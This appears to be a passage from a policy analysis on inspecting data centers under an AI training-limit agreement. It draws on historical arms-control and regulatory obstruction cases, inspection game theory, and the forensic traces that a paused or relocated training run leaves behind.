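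The records would also have to account for all the chips, much as the uranium entering a plant has to match the uranium leaving it. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. If the operator falsely reported a fifth of the chips as idle or under repair, it could hide 48,000 chip-hours a day and complete the 10²⁵ FLOP run in just under five months. Inspectors could check the reported idle time against power meter readings, because busy chips use far more electricity than idle ones.

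Computing records are harder to verify than records at a fuel plant, where inspectors can weigh a cylinder themselves. A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the operator submitted it, so an operator could submit false but consistent records from the start. Inspectors would need an independent check, such as repeating part of the recorded computation or comparing the records with readings from sealed meters.

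A mailbox also can't account for chips that the operator never declared. Inspectors could look for these at declared sites by arriving unannounced and counting the hardware.

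## Evidence removed while inspectors waited

A host with too little warning to hide its evidence can gain time by refusing to let inspectors in. Iraq gained three days this way from nuclear inspectors in 1991, and Iran gained more than five months in 2003. In 2015, tax investigators got into the Montreal office of the ride-hailing company Uber, but the company locked them out of the computers. Its staff acted as soon as they heard of the raid. Uber's delay was the shortest but may have done the most damage, because what inspectors could still find depended mainly on the kind of evidence.

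### Iraq, June 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear material and equipment and to accept immediate inspections. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections with help from a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes the first visit, from 14 to 22 May 1991. Bombing had destroyed every important building at the Tuwaitha research center. The Iraqis had also stripped out the equipment and seemed to have wrecked some buildings further and scattered debris to cover traces of earlier work. Inspectors found a better clue at Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made electrical transformers. The site had needed a huge supply of electricity, which did not fit that explanation.

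As the first team left, American satellites photographed workers digging up discs buried just outside Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by separating its isotopes in a magnetic field. Each was 12 feet (3.7 meters) across and weighed 40 tons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992).

A second team went to find the magnets. Iraqi soldiers turned it away from the Abu Ghraib barracks near Baghdad on 23 June and again two days later. The American delegate says in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) that the inspectors at one point had to step aside to let heavy moving equipment into the site. When Iraq admitted the team on 26 June, the magnets were gone.

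*Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000) gives the chief inspector's own account of what happened next. The IAEA routinely told Iraq at least 24 hours ahead where a team was going, and Kay concluded that inspectors who gave this notice were unlikely to find anything. American intelligence had traced the magnets to a military camp near Fallujah. Kay told the Iraqis that the team would drive "toward" a base it had already visited, expecting them to hear "to". On the morning of 28 June, his driver made a sudden U-turn across the highway and stopped at the camp's gate.

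The commander refused to let the team in but allowed a few inspectors to climb a water tower inside the fence. Ninety seconds into their video, dust rises behind the base as trucks leave through a back exit that satellite analysts had missed. Other inspectors drove around the camp and photographed the magnets on the trucks while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Kay remembered more than 85 vehicles, and Thorne puts the number at nearly a hundred. Some had stalled in the rush, and many carried equipment the Iraqis had not had time to cover.

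A high-level UN mission reported in *Lettre datée du 4 juillet 1991* (Pérez de Cuéllar, 1991) that Iraqi officials showed inspectors other equipment in place of the items seen on 28 June, and complained that the inspectors had given too little notice and had come during a religious holiday. The head of Iraq's atomic energy commission still denied that the country had ever had an enrichment program. On 7 July, under threat of tougher action by the Security Council, Iraq declared three methods of enrichment. It had buried most of the equipment in the desert and had tried to blow some of it up, but the magnets were too thick.

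Three days were therefore enough to empty a site but not to get rid of what had been there. Documents were easier to hide. In March 1996, Iraq kept inspectors out of another site for a day, and all the important documents were gone when they got in, according to a chronology by the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Inspectors did better when they reached documents before Iraq could remove them. In September 1991, they entered two buildings in central Baghdad and seized a progress report on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi authorities then held them in a parking lot for four days, but the inspectors kept the report.

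### Kalaye Electric, 2003

In February 2003 the IAEA asked to visit the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, where Iran made centrifuge parts, and to swab surfaces for uranium particles. Iran declined and said it had never used nuclear material there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003) records Iran's argument that such visits were obligatory only for states with an Additional Protocol in force.

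Iran then let inspectors see part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but in July it again refused to let them take samples. They took samples between 9 and 12 August, about 168 days after the first request. By then Iran had altered the building considerably. Its officials said they were turning a storage facility into a laboratory, but the IAEA warned in its August report that the changes might affect the accuracy of the samples. Inspectors could recognize the changes because they had seen part of the building in March, so a first visit can be useful even if inspectors are only allowed to look.

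Despite the renovation, the samples contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October, Iran admitted testing centrifuges at the workshop with uranium gas. According to the IAEA's November report, the tests used 1.9 kg of gas that Iran had earlier claimed to have lost through leaking valves.

The particles disproved Iran's claim that no nuclear material had been at the workshop, but they could not show by themselves who had enriched the uranium. Iran said that the highly enriched uranium had arrived on imported centrifuge parts and that it had never enriched uranium above 1.2 percent itself. In early 2006 the IAEA was still investigating where some of the particles had come from.

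### Uber's Montreal office, 2015

In May 2015, about ten investigators from Quebec's tax authority entered Uber's office in Montreal with a warrant to collect evidence. Uber had trained its managers abroad to page a special number if this happened. Staff in San Francisco then logged off every computer in the Montreal office, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Uber's Secret Tool for Keeping the Cops in the Dark* (2018).

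Uber has confirmed that it had such a tool. The Associated Press' *Uber used secret technology to hinder investigations in Montreal and other cities* reports that the tool could lock computers and phones and change passwords from headquarters. Uber used it from spring 2015 until late 2016 in several cities, including Paris, Brussels and Hong Kong.

Accounts differ on whether Uber encrypted the data or erased it. Samuel Spangenberg, a former Uber investigator who was suing the company, said in a court declaration that Uber would cut all connectivity during raids. Business Insider's *Uber encrypts its computers from afar when the government raids its offices* reports that Spangenberg described encrypting the Montreal laptops remotely. iPhone in Canada's *Uber Reportedly Erased Evidence Before Revenu Quebec's Raid on Montreal Offices* reports that Uber erased them. A spokesperson for Travis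 Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, later said that the company's procedures did not delete data.

Uber challenged the warrants in court and lost. Judge Guy Cournoyer wrote that its conduct had "all the characteristics of an attempt to obstruct justice". The ruling upheld the search as lawful but did not convict Uber of obstruction. The investigators had a legal right to the evidence and were standing next to the computers, but people in another country controlled access to the data.

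### Magnets, particles and remote data

| Evidence | Time the host gained | What the host did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calutron magnets (Iraq, 1991) | 3 days | Moved them to another camp | The magnets, which inspectors photographed two days later |
| Documents (Iraq, 1996) | 1 day | Removed the important ones | Nothing important at the site |
| Uranium particles (Iran, 2003) | More than 5 months | Renovated the building | Particles of enriched uranium |
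| Office computers (Uber, 2015) | Not needed | Locked them from abroad | Possibly the data, but out of reach |

A data center's servers are most like the magnets, because moving thousands of them takes many trucks and a lot of time. But a server weighs far less than 40 tons and fits in an ordinary truck, so inspectors probably couldn't tell a removal from a routine delivery in satellite images. Records made at the gate, like those the chemical weapons treaty requires, would be more useful.

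The particles have no obvious counterpart in a data center. Logs and checkpoints are more like Uber's records. Operators usually manage large clusters over a network, so someone in another city can delete a log as easily as someone in the building.

At an office like Uber's, where the records are on servers elsewhere, investigators need the connection to stay open so they can copy them. If the records are inside the data center, inspectors need to block outside administrators' accounts before anyone can use them to delete files. Blocking only those accounts would let the site keep serving customers, which a total freeze on outgoing data would not. Inspectors would still have to know about every account that can delete files, and an operator could schedule a deletion in advance.

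### Freezing a site once inspectors name it

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union limited what a host could remove before inspectors arrived. For most short-notice inspections of missile bases, the procedure was:

1. Inspectors announced that they were coming at least 16 hours before they landed, without naming the site.
2. They named it after they arrived in the country.
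3. Within one hour, the host had to stop moving missiles and other items covered by the treaty out of the site.
4. The host had to bring the inspectors to the site within nine hours of the naming.

The host therefore knew the location for up to nine hours but could lawfully move missiles only during the first hour. That is little time to load a large missile and drive it away, and a satellite might photograph the attempt. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, kept the one-hour rule. It also based some of the inspectors' checks on the missiles present when the freeze began, so that any missile removed later would be noticeably missing.

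A freeze also makes a violation easier to prove. On 28 June 1991, the acting chief inspector in Iraq asked the military not to move any vehicles or equipment until the inspection was over. The *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991) condemned Iraq for ignoring this request, among other things. A photograph of a loaded truck leaving the camp was enough to prove that Iraq had ignored the request, even before experts identified the cargo.

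A one-hour rule would keep most of a data center's servers in place, but a freeze on records would have to start as soon as the inspectorate named the site. If the data center sent reports to a mailbox automatically, few records would still need to be frozen.

START also limited each side to 15 inspections a year to check declared data or visit suspect sites, with no more than two at any one facility. Such limits protect the host from harassment, but after a facility's second inspection, the host knows it won't face another of these inspections there that year. Under an AI agreement with a similar limit, that would be a good time for a violator to start a run.

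### The 24-day limit in the Iran agreement

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China put a deadline on disputes like the one over Kalaye Electric. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, with its usual 24 hours' notice. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, the agreement allowed:

- 14 days for Iran and the IAEA to settle the matter between themselves
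- 7 days for a commission of the parties to decide what Iran had to do
- 3 days for Iran to do it

14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days

The commission had eight members, including Iran and the European Union, and needed five votes to decide. The United States and the Europeans could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China.

Critics thought 24 days was too long. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, argued that the delay would make it harder to detect undeclared sites, which were already the weakest point of the system. A small centrifuge workshop might be gone by then. Some work on a weapon, such as testing explosives or running computer models, might involve no uranium. Critics could also point to Lavizan-Shian, a site in Tehran that Iran razed before inspectors took samples there in 2004. The samples contained no nuclear material, but the buildings and soil were gone, so the result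 was weak evidence of what Iran had done there.

The US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, replied that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove in 24 days. At Kalaye Electric, Iran had about seven times as long and still failed to remove them. Supporters added that satellites could watch a disputed site in the meantime, and that a hurried demolition would look suspicious. They also pointed out that the Additional Protocol had no comparable deadline for resolving disputes, so under the Protocol alone a dispute might never end.

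Moniz had the better argument about work with uranium, and the critics had the better one about work without it. AI training belongs in the second group. A delay also gives an operator time to finish the job. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 29 days on 10,000 chips, so during a 24-day dispute the operator could complete

24 / 29 = 83 percent

of it. An inspectorate that won the dispute might then arrive after the model was nearly ready. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the site to stop all large jobs while a dispute continued. The host would then have a reason to settle quickly, although an innocent host would pay heavily for a false accusation.

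### European fines for obstruction

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, often arrives at companies unannounced to look for evidence of cartels. It can seal rooms overnight and fine a company for interfering with the search, whether or not it ever proves a cartel. Its cases cover several ways of tampering with evidence:

| Company | What happened | Fine |
|---|---|---|
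| E.ON Energie (Germany) | Inspectors returned in the morning to find a broken seal on a door | €38 million (2008) |
| EPH and a subsidiary (Czech Republic) | Staff regained access to a blocked email account and diverted incoming messages | €2.5 million (2012) |
| International Flavors & Fragrances (United States) | A senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages after learning of the inspection | €15.9 million (2024) |

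E.ON suggested that vibration or a cleaning product might have damaged the seal. The EU's courts upheld the fine, and the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had opened the door or taken a document. Inspectors therefore did not have to establish what was in the room before the seal broke, which is often impossible.

The EPH case is closest to what inspectors might face in a data center. The inspectors were already in the building and had told the company to block certain email accounts. An employee then had the IT department redirect incoming messages elsewhere. Inspectors who rely on an operator's staff to freeze its systems need a way to check that the staff have done it.

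These fines may be too small to deter a company with a lot to hide. The Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its annual turnover for obstruction but up to 10 percent for a cartel. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limits are €100 million and €1 billion. If destroying documents cut the chance of the maximum cartel fine from 60 to 20 percent, the company would avoid an expected

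(0.6 − 0.2) × €1 billion = €400 million

in fines, at a cost of no more than €100 million. The Commission can narrow this gap by treating obstruction as a reason to increase the cartel fine. In 2007 it raised Sony's fine in a videotape cartel by 30 percent because one employee had refused to answer questions and another had shredded documents. But that works only if enough evidence survives to prove the cartel.

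### When obstruction is itself a violation

Iraq and Iran both kept inspectors away from evidence of uranium enrichment, but only Iraq clearly broke a rule by doing so. Iraq had accepted a resolution that required immediate inspections, so the Security Council could call its refusals "flagrant violations" within days. In August 1991 the Council passed *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which demanded that Iraq allow unrestricted access and stop moving or destroying equipment. Iran did not have to declare that its Kalaye workshop made centrifuge parts, and the IAEA had based its request for access on Iran's stated policy of transparency. When inspectors found the building altered, the IAEA's Board of Governors could only note this "with concern".

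An AI agreement would therefore have to say exactly what the host must do and by when. Requiring the host to open the door within two hours of notice, for example, would avoid arguments about what counts as "prompt" access. The agreement would also need to list what the operator may not do after notice, such as removing servers, deleting logs, changing passwords or cutting off the inspectors' access. The Uber case shows why these duties must apply to the operator's staff everywhere, including at a headquarters in another country.

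Servers sometimes crash on their own, so the rules couldn't automatically treat a failure during an inspection as obstruction. They could still require the operator to leave the failed machine in place and preserve its logs. An agreement could also follow the European approach and punish negligence as well as intent, since inspectors can rarely prove why a log disappeared.

Clear rules would also make a refusal more informative. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30 percent chance that a site is hiding a forbidden run. A guilty operator would obstruct them 60 percent of the time. If the rules protect trade secrets well, an innocent operator would do so only 10 percent of the time. After a refusal, the probability of guilt is

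(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

If the rules protected secrets badly, innocent operators might refuse 40 percent of the time, and the same refusal would raise the probability only to 39 percent. Managed access therefore helps inspectors as well as hosts, because it gives innocent operators fewer reasons to refuse.

Even 72 percent is far from proof of a forbidden run, so obstruction has to be a separate violation. The penalty for it should be at least as severe as the penalty for the run. Otherwise, a government close to finishing a valuable model might keep inspectors out and accept the lesser penalty.

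Someone also has to declare the violation. The Security Council was united in 1991, but the Washington Institute describes how the Council's response to Iraqi obstruction weakened as its members became divided. When the documents disappeared in March 1996, the Council expressed "growing concern" and demanded that Iraq comply, but it had not declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations since 1993. An AI agreement could avoid relying on such unity by automatically treating a missed deadline as a violation unless a large majority of the parties voted to excuse it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already applies the same principle to requests for challenge inspections.

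## How much random inspections slow a run they never catch

Even if inspectors never catch a forbidden run, the violator loses training time with each pause. Suppose a violator needs 90 days of computation to finish its run at a declared site. Inspectors visit on random dates, 12 times a year on average, and the violator always pauses the run in time.

### Lost time on a 90-day run

Call the average number of visits per day *r* and the training time lost per visit *L*. The violator can expect 90 × *r* visits during 90 days of computation, so on average the run takes

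90 + (90 × r) × L = 90 × (1 + r × L) days

At 12 visits a year, *r* is 12/365 and the run can expect 2.96 visits, or about three.

The value of *L* depends on how long the inspectors stay and when the violator has to stop. A chemical weapons challenge inspection can last 84 hours (3.5 days) once the inspectors are inside. A violator that trains until just before they enter loses only those 3.5 days:

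90 × (1 + 12/365 × 3.5) = 100 days

If the site has to look idle from the moment of notice, perhaps because a meter is recording its power use, the violator also loses the 12 hours of notice and up to 108 hours before inspectors get access. The loss is then 204 hours, or 8.5 days, and the run takes 115 days. Restarting adds only minutes per visit.

| Type of visit | Time lost per visit | 12 visits a year | Weekly visits |
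|---|---|---|---|
| One-day visit on two hours' notice | 1 day | 93 days | 103 days |
| 84-hour inspection, training until access | 3.5 days | 100 days | 135 days |
| 84-hour inspection, idle from notice | 8.5 days | 115 days | 199 days |

These figures are averages. If a visit is equally likely every day, the violator has a 5 percent chance of finishing the run without a visit. It has an 8 percent chance of at least six visits, which would delay the run by 21 days or more at 3.5 days each.

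The formula also assumes that the inspectorate schedules no new visit while one is under way. If it kept to an average of one visit per calendar week, 3.5-day inspections would take up half the violator's time and the run would last 180 days. Inspections that each took up 8.5 days would overlap, and the run would never finish.

Random timing adds little or nothing to the delay. Twelve visits announced in advance would delay the violator by as many days as twelve surprise visits, or slightly fewer, since it could schedule maintenance for the days it had to stop anyway. Surprise matters only if the inspectors have some chance of finding evidence.

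### The chance of detection over several visits

Let *q* be the chance that a visit exposes the run despite the pause, for example because the records don't add up or an engineer talks. If visits come at random and each has the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − exp(−expected visits × q)

For three expected visits and *q* = 0.2, this is

1 − exp(−0.6) = 0.45

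Exactly three visits would give 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. The random schedule does slightly worse because the violator may get fewer than three visits.

| Chance of exposure per visit | 12 visits a year | Weekly visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 77% | Over 99% |

Even a small chance per visit adds up if inspectors come often.

A violator would probably hide the run the same way each time, so assuming that visits are independent overstates the chance of detection. If there is a 20 percent chance that the method has a flaw, and inspectors always notice a flaw, the first visit may expose the run but later ones add very little. The chance of detection is 19 percent with 12 visits a year and 20 percent with weekly visits. To do better, inspectors would have to vary what they check.

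### Many sites, or a second site

So far the inspectors have had only one site to visit. If 12 visits a year are split equally among several declared sites, and the violator uses one of them, both the delay and the risk shrink quickly.

| Declared sites | Expected visits during the run | Average delay at 3.5 days per visit | Chance of detection at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96 | 10 days | 45% |
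| 4 | 0.74 | 2.6 days | 14% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1 day | 6% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 5 hours | 1% |

A violator might instead divide the run equally among four sites and let the other three continue during a visit. Each visit then delays the run only a quarter as much, so the average delay is again 2.6 days. But every visit now reaches a site that hosts part of the run. If inspectors are equally likely to detect the run at each site, the chance of detection stays at 45 percent, compared with 14 percent for a violator that keeps the whole run at one of the four sites.

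Moving the run reduces the delay further. If a second site can continue at a quarter of the original speed, a 3.5-day inspection sets the run back 2.6 days, and the 90-day run takes 98 days instead of 100. If the second site has enough free chips to continue at full speed and a 100 Gbps link, sending the checkpoint and restarting takes about half an hour, so three visits would delay the run by about an hour and a half.

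An inspectorate with too few inspectors to cover every site also has to decide whether to split them up. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyzes this choice for two inspected parties. If each additional inspector adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspectorate should spread its inspectors evenly. If each adds more than the one before, it should send them all to one party chosen at random. A large data center may be closer to the second case, at least for small teams, because two or three people could learn little there in a day.

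### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued before about how many inspections are enough. During the test ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. According to Time's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send spies.

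In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections, but Moscow would allow no more than two or three, according to the Arms Control Association. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its figure to seven. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed.

Both governments' numbers were annual limits, and American officials looked for a compromise by changing the period or area the limits covered. In April 1963, the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* described a British and American offer of a fixed total, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, an average of 4.3 a year.

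Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, proposed a more elaborate plan in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*. He pointed out that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in two remote areas, the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka. The Soviet Union had few secrets to protect there. His plan allowed 15 inspections over five years for the whole country, with no more than four in any year, and another 10 for the Kuriles alone, with no more than three in any year. Khrushchev could say that he had kept to an average of three a year for the country as a whole, while the United States could make up to seven in a year when it was especially suspicious. The annual limits answered a Soviet objection that Washington might use up all its inspections at once and then leave the treaty.

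But on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American and British negotiators said they would accept a ban on tests in three environments without inspections. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which Daley notes were the ones that required intrusive verification.

### Dresher's inspection game

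The value of an inspection quota also depends on how many events it has to cover. Dresher studied this problem at the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), with seismic events under a test ban as one application. In the basic game, an inspector has *m* inspections for *n* periods or events. The other side can cheat in one of them and sees each inspection as it happens. The inspector catches the cheating only by inspecting in the same period. The other side's payoff is 1 for cheating successfully, −1 for getting caught, and 0 for obeying the rules.

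The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. Let *p* be the chance that the inspector visits in the first period.

- If the violator cheats at once, it expects (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*.
- If it waits, it sees whether the inspector comes. If so, which happens with probability *p*, it can cheat safely in the second period and gain 1. If not, the inspector is certain to come in the second period, so it obeys and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth *p*.

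The inspector does best by making the violator's two expected gains equal, so 1 − 2*p* = *p* and *p* = 1/3. The violator's expected gain is then also 1/3. A predictable inspector would do much worse, because the violator could cheat in the uninspected period and gain 1.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a solution for any number of periods and inspections. With Dresher's payoffs, the violator's expected gain is

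C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. Applied to the 1963 dispute, the formula gives very different results depending on how many suspicious events a year produces:

| Suspicious events | Gain with 3 inspections | Gain with 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The four extra inspections remove most of the incentive to cheat when there are 12 events, but barely reduce it when there are 100. These event counts are only illustrations, but for the same reason, the parties couldn't judge how well a quota of data center inspections would deter cheating until they knew how many sites it had to cover.

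The game also shows a weakness of fixed quotas. Von Stengel finds that if the inspector can commit in advance to the right probabilities, the other side obeys as long as some inspections remain. After the last one, it can cheat safely. The 90-day example avoids this because every training day carries the same chance of a visit regardless of earlier visits, so the violator never knows whether it has seen the last one.

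Another version of the game allows repeated violations with different rewards. For example, a thief stealing nuclear material might gain most from the theft that provides the last of the material needed for a bomb. Training is similar, because a finished model is usually worth far more than a half-trained one. The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which is useful because the inspector wouldn't know that number.

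A violator that can pause doesn't follow the rules of the game, because it chooses after it learns whether the inspector is coming. It cheats in every period without an inspection and complies in the others, so the inspector never catches it. The *m* inspections only delay the run by *m* periods, which is the delay calculated for the 90-day run.

### The best date for one surprise visit

In Dresher's game, a violation disappears at the end of its period. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) studies violations that remain detectable until an inspection finds them. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) applies Diamond's result to nuclear plants, where a full inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any diversion of material. The inspectorate also makes one earlier visit and wants to minimize the expected delay between a violation and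 its detection.

If the operator knows that the visit will come at midyear, it can start the violation on the first day, and the visit will reveal it half a year later. If it starts just after the visit instead, the final inspection will also find the violation after half a year. Any other fixed date leaves a gap of more than half a year either before or after the visit.

A random date does better if the operator can't see the visit. Write *f*(*s*) for the probability density of a visit at time *s*. An operator that puts off its start from *s* by a tiny amount *ds* shortens the delay before detection by *ds*. But there is a chance *f*(*s*) × *ds* that the visit falls in that gap, and then the violation lasts for the remaining 1 − *s* of the year. The inspectorate should make these effects cancel, so that the operator gains nothing by choosing its moment:

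f(s) × (1 − s) = 1, so f(s) = 1 / (1 − s)

The probabilities have to add up to 1, which fixes the last possible date for the visit, *b*:

∫₀ᵇ dt / (1 − t) = −ln(1 − b) = 1, so b = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

An operator that starts at *b* has missed the visit and waits for the final inspection, a delay of

1 − b = 1/e ≈ 0.37

Over a year, the best random inspection date cuts the expected delay from 183 days to 134, and inspectors never visit after about day 231. Any start before then gives the operator the same expected delay, and a later one gives less. The inspectorate can't shorten the delay further, because the operator also has a random strategy that guarantees an expected delay of at least 1/e of the year.

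Random timing works nearly as well when inspectors have few dates to choose from as when they have many. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) gives an expected delay of 0.39 for 12 possible dates and 0.37 for 100.

However, the advantage depends on the operator not noticing the inspections. Remote checks may go unnoticed, but an operator will know when inspectors have been in the building and can wait for them to leave before starting a run. The table uses Avenhaus and Krieger's results for a one-year period, with an approximation for 12 unseen visits.

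| Visits before the final inspection | Expected delay if the operator can't see them | Expected delay if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 days | 183 days |
| 2 | 78 days | 122 days |
| 3 | 55 days | 91 days |
| 12 | 15 days | 28 days |

In the right-hand column, evenly spaced visits on fixed dates work as well as any random schedule. Surprise is more useful when evidence can be removed, for example when an enrichment plant can ship away a cylinder.

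All of these figures assume that a violation remains visible once it has begun. If a single unseen visit has only a chance *q* of finding it, the best expected delay becomes

e^(−q)

With *q* = 1, the expected delay is 0.37, as before. With *q* = 0.2, it is 0.82, or 299 days. For a violator that always pauses and leaves no other evidence, *q* is zero and the expected delay is 1, the same as with no visit. Even that is too optimistic, because the final inspection would also find nothing. Such a violator would still lose the time it spends paused, but the model leaves this out because it assumes that inspections take no time.

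In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) point out that inspectors can reach the same detection time with a few thorough visits or many less reliable ones. Inspectors face a similar choice with the 90-day run. Doubling *q* raises the chance of detection as much as doubling the number of visits, without interrupting everyone else more often.

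### What honest operators pay

If inspectors require a site to stop all work, honest operators lose as much time as violators. Twelve 3.5-day inspections a year would stop the site for 42 days, or 12 percent of its computing time. If each inspection took 8.5 days, the site would lose 102 days, or 28 percent.

At a site whose 16,000 chips cost $400 million, 42 idle days a year waste about $11.5 million of the chips' value if the owner writes them off over four years. This figure excludes staff, buildings and lost sales. Customers would also lose service or have to wait, and researchers unconnected to the forbidden run would have to postpone their experiments.

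The total looks worse when most sites are innocent. If one site in 50 hides a run and inspectors stop work at all of them 12 times a year, the 49 honest sites lose

49 × 42 = 2,058 site-days a year

to delay the violator's 90-day run by about ten days. Everyone's lawful training also slows down, so the violator may not lose any ground to its competitors.

Inspections that let lawful work continue avoid much of this waste. An honest operator could keep serving customers while inspectors examined a sample of its chips, but a violator that paused its run would still lose the time it spent paused.

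Governments would probably insist on such arrangements. Baker found that negotiators in nuclear arms control faced pressure to limit both disruption and financial cost. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the expense and disruption of inspecting data centers would be similar to or less than what states have accepted for nuclear nonproliferation. But those inspections would check monitoring mechanisms built into the chips, which is a much smaller demand than shutting down whole sites for weeks each year.

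### When the delay is worth having

Twelve visits a year don't hinder a well-funded violator much through delay alone. Adding ten days to a 90-day run is similar to the loss Meta had when training Llama 3 405B, where ordinary interruptions took up to 10 percent of the time. If frontier training compute doubles every six months, it grows by only about 4 percent in ten days.

A violator could also avoid the delay by buying more chips. If training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, the violator needs 12 percent more to finish in 90 days despite the visits. For a run on 16,000 chips, that means about 1,840 more, costing roughly $46 million. If 12 visits a year have to cover 50 sites, the average delay is five hours, which the violator can ignore.

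Inspections slow a run more when inspectors are on site for a large share of the time. Weekly 3.5-day inspections add 45 days, and avoiding that delay would take 8,000 more chips, at a cost of $200 million. A violator that can't get more chips has to accept the delay. The delay could matter if two developers are close to the same result, or if governments expect to have a new safeguard in place soon, but it matters much less if the finished model will be useful for years.

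A longer run also gives other sources more time to expose it. If there is a 0.5 percent chance each day that an employee reports the run, the chance of a report is 36 percent over 90 days and 49 percent over 135. Weekly visits with even a 5 percent chance of success each would add more than the extra time does, since on their own they would have a 47 percent chance of exposing the run.

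## What a stopped or relocated run leaves behind

Frequent inspections can expose a run that an operator always pauses before inspectors arrive, but only if each visit has some chance of finding other evidence of it. Suppose a team enters a hall of 2,000 servers six hours after the operator stopped a forbidden run on the hall's 16,000 GPUs. The GPUs are now processing customers' requests, which the agreement permits. The team can examine the servers, storage, logs and power supply, and talk to the staff.

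### Inside the servers

GPU memory is one of the least promising places to look, even though it held the model a few hours ago. Researchers have, however, repeatedly used one program to recover data that another left there. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) found that NVIDIA GPUs did not clear their memory between programs. A second program could read all of the first one's data if it requested exactly the same amount of memory. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) recovered images left behind by ordinary programs such as web browsers. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a similar leak from a small area of memory where AI programs keep inputs, outputs and weights.

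These leaks are security flaws that manufacturers try to fix, so inspectors can't rely on them. GPU memory also loses its contents without power, and six hours of customers' requests would have overwritten much of what the run left.

The drives in each server keep their contents without power. They may hold software, training data and pieces of a checkpoint. If the operator had spread a 14 TB checkpoint evenly over the hall, each server would have only 7 GB of it. Inspectors might be able to tell from one piece that the server had taken part in training, but they would probably need many more to work out the model's size.

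Each GPU also reports its temperature, power draw and how busy it is. These are live readings, so they now reflect the work of handling customers' requests. Earlier readings survive only if the operator's monitoring software saved them. Counts of memory errors can last much longer, but they show faults in the chip, not what it was computing.

Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine remotely. It typically logs restarts, overheating and hardware faults. Those entries could contradict an operator's claim that a server was switched off last week, but they don't show which program it was running.

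### Storage and logs

A complete checkpoint in shared storage would be the most valuable find. Inspectors could count the model's parameters and read how far the run had got through its data. For a model with a trillion parameters that had processed 2 trillion tokens, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, inspectors would count only those. The operator could have changed the recorded number of tokens, but inspectors could check it by testing the model. If the model performed as well as models trained on far more data, the recorded number would look too low.

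The checkpoint alone doesn't show where the training took place, because the operator could have copied it from another site. Inspectors need the job scheduler's log to determine the location. The scheduler is the program that assigns chips to jobs, and its log normally records who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long.

Operators can keep such logs for months. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a published dataset from the Shanghai AI Lab that covers 880,000 jobs over six months. Inspectors would need software to search that many entries, and an operator could give a large training job a harmless name. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most chip-hours.

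Network switches count the data passing through each port, and many operators save these counts. Heavy, regular traffic among thousands of servers would suggest they were working on a single job. If the operator moved the run, the counts might also show 14 TB leaving the building. A telecommunications company that carried the data could have a record of the volume, but not if the operator ran its own equipment on a private fiber.

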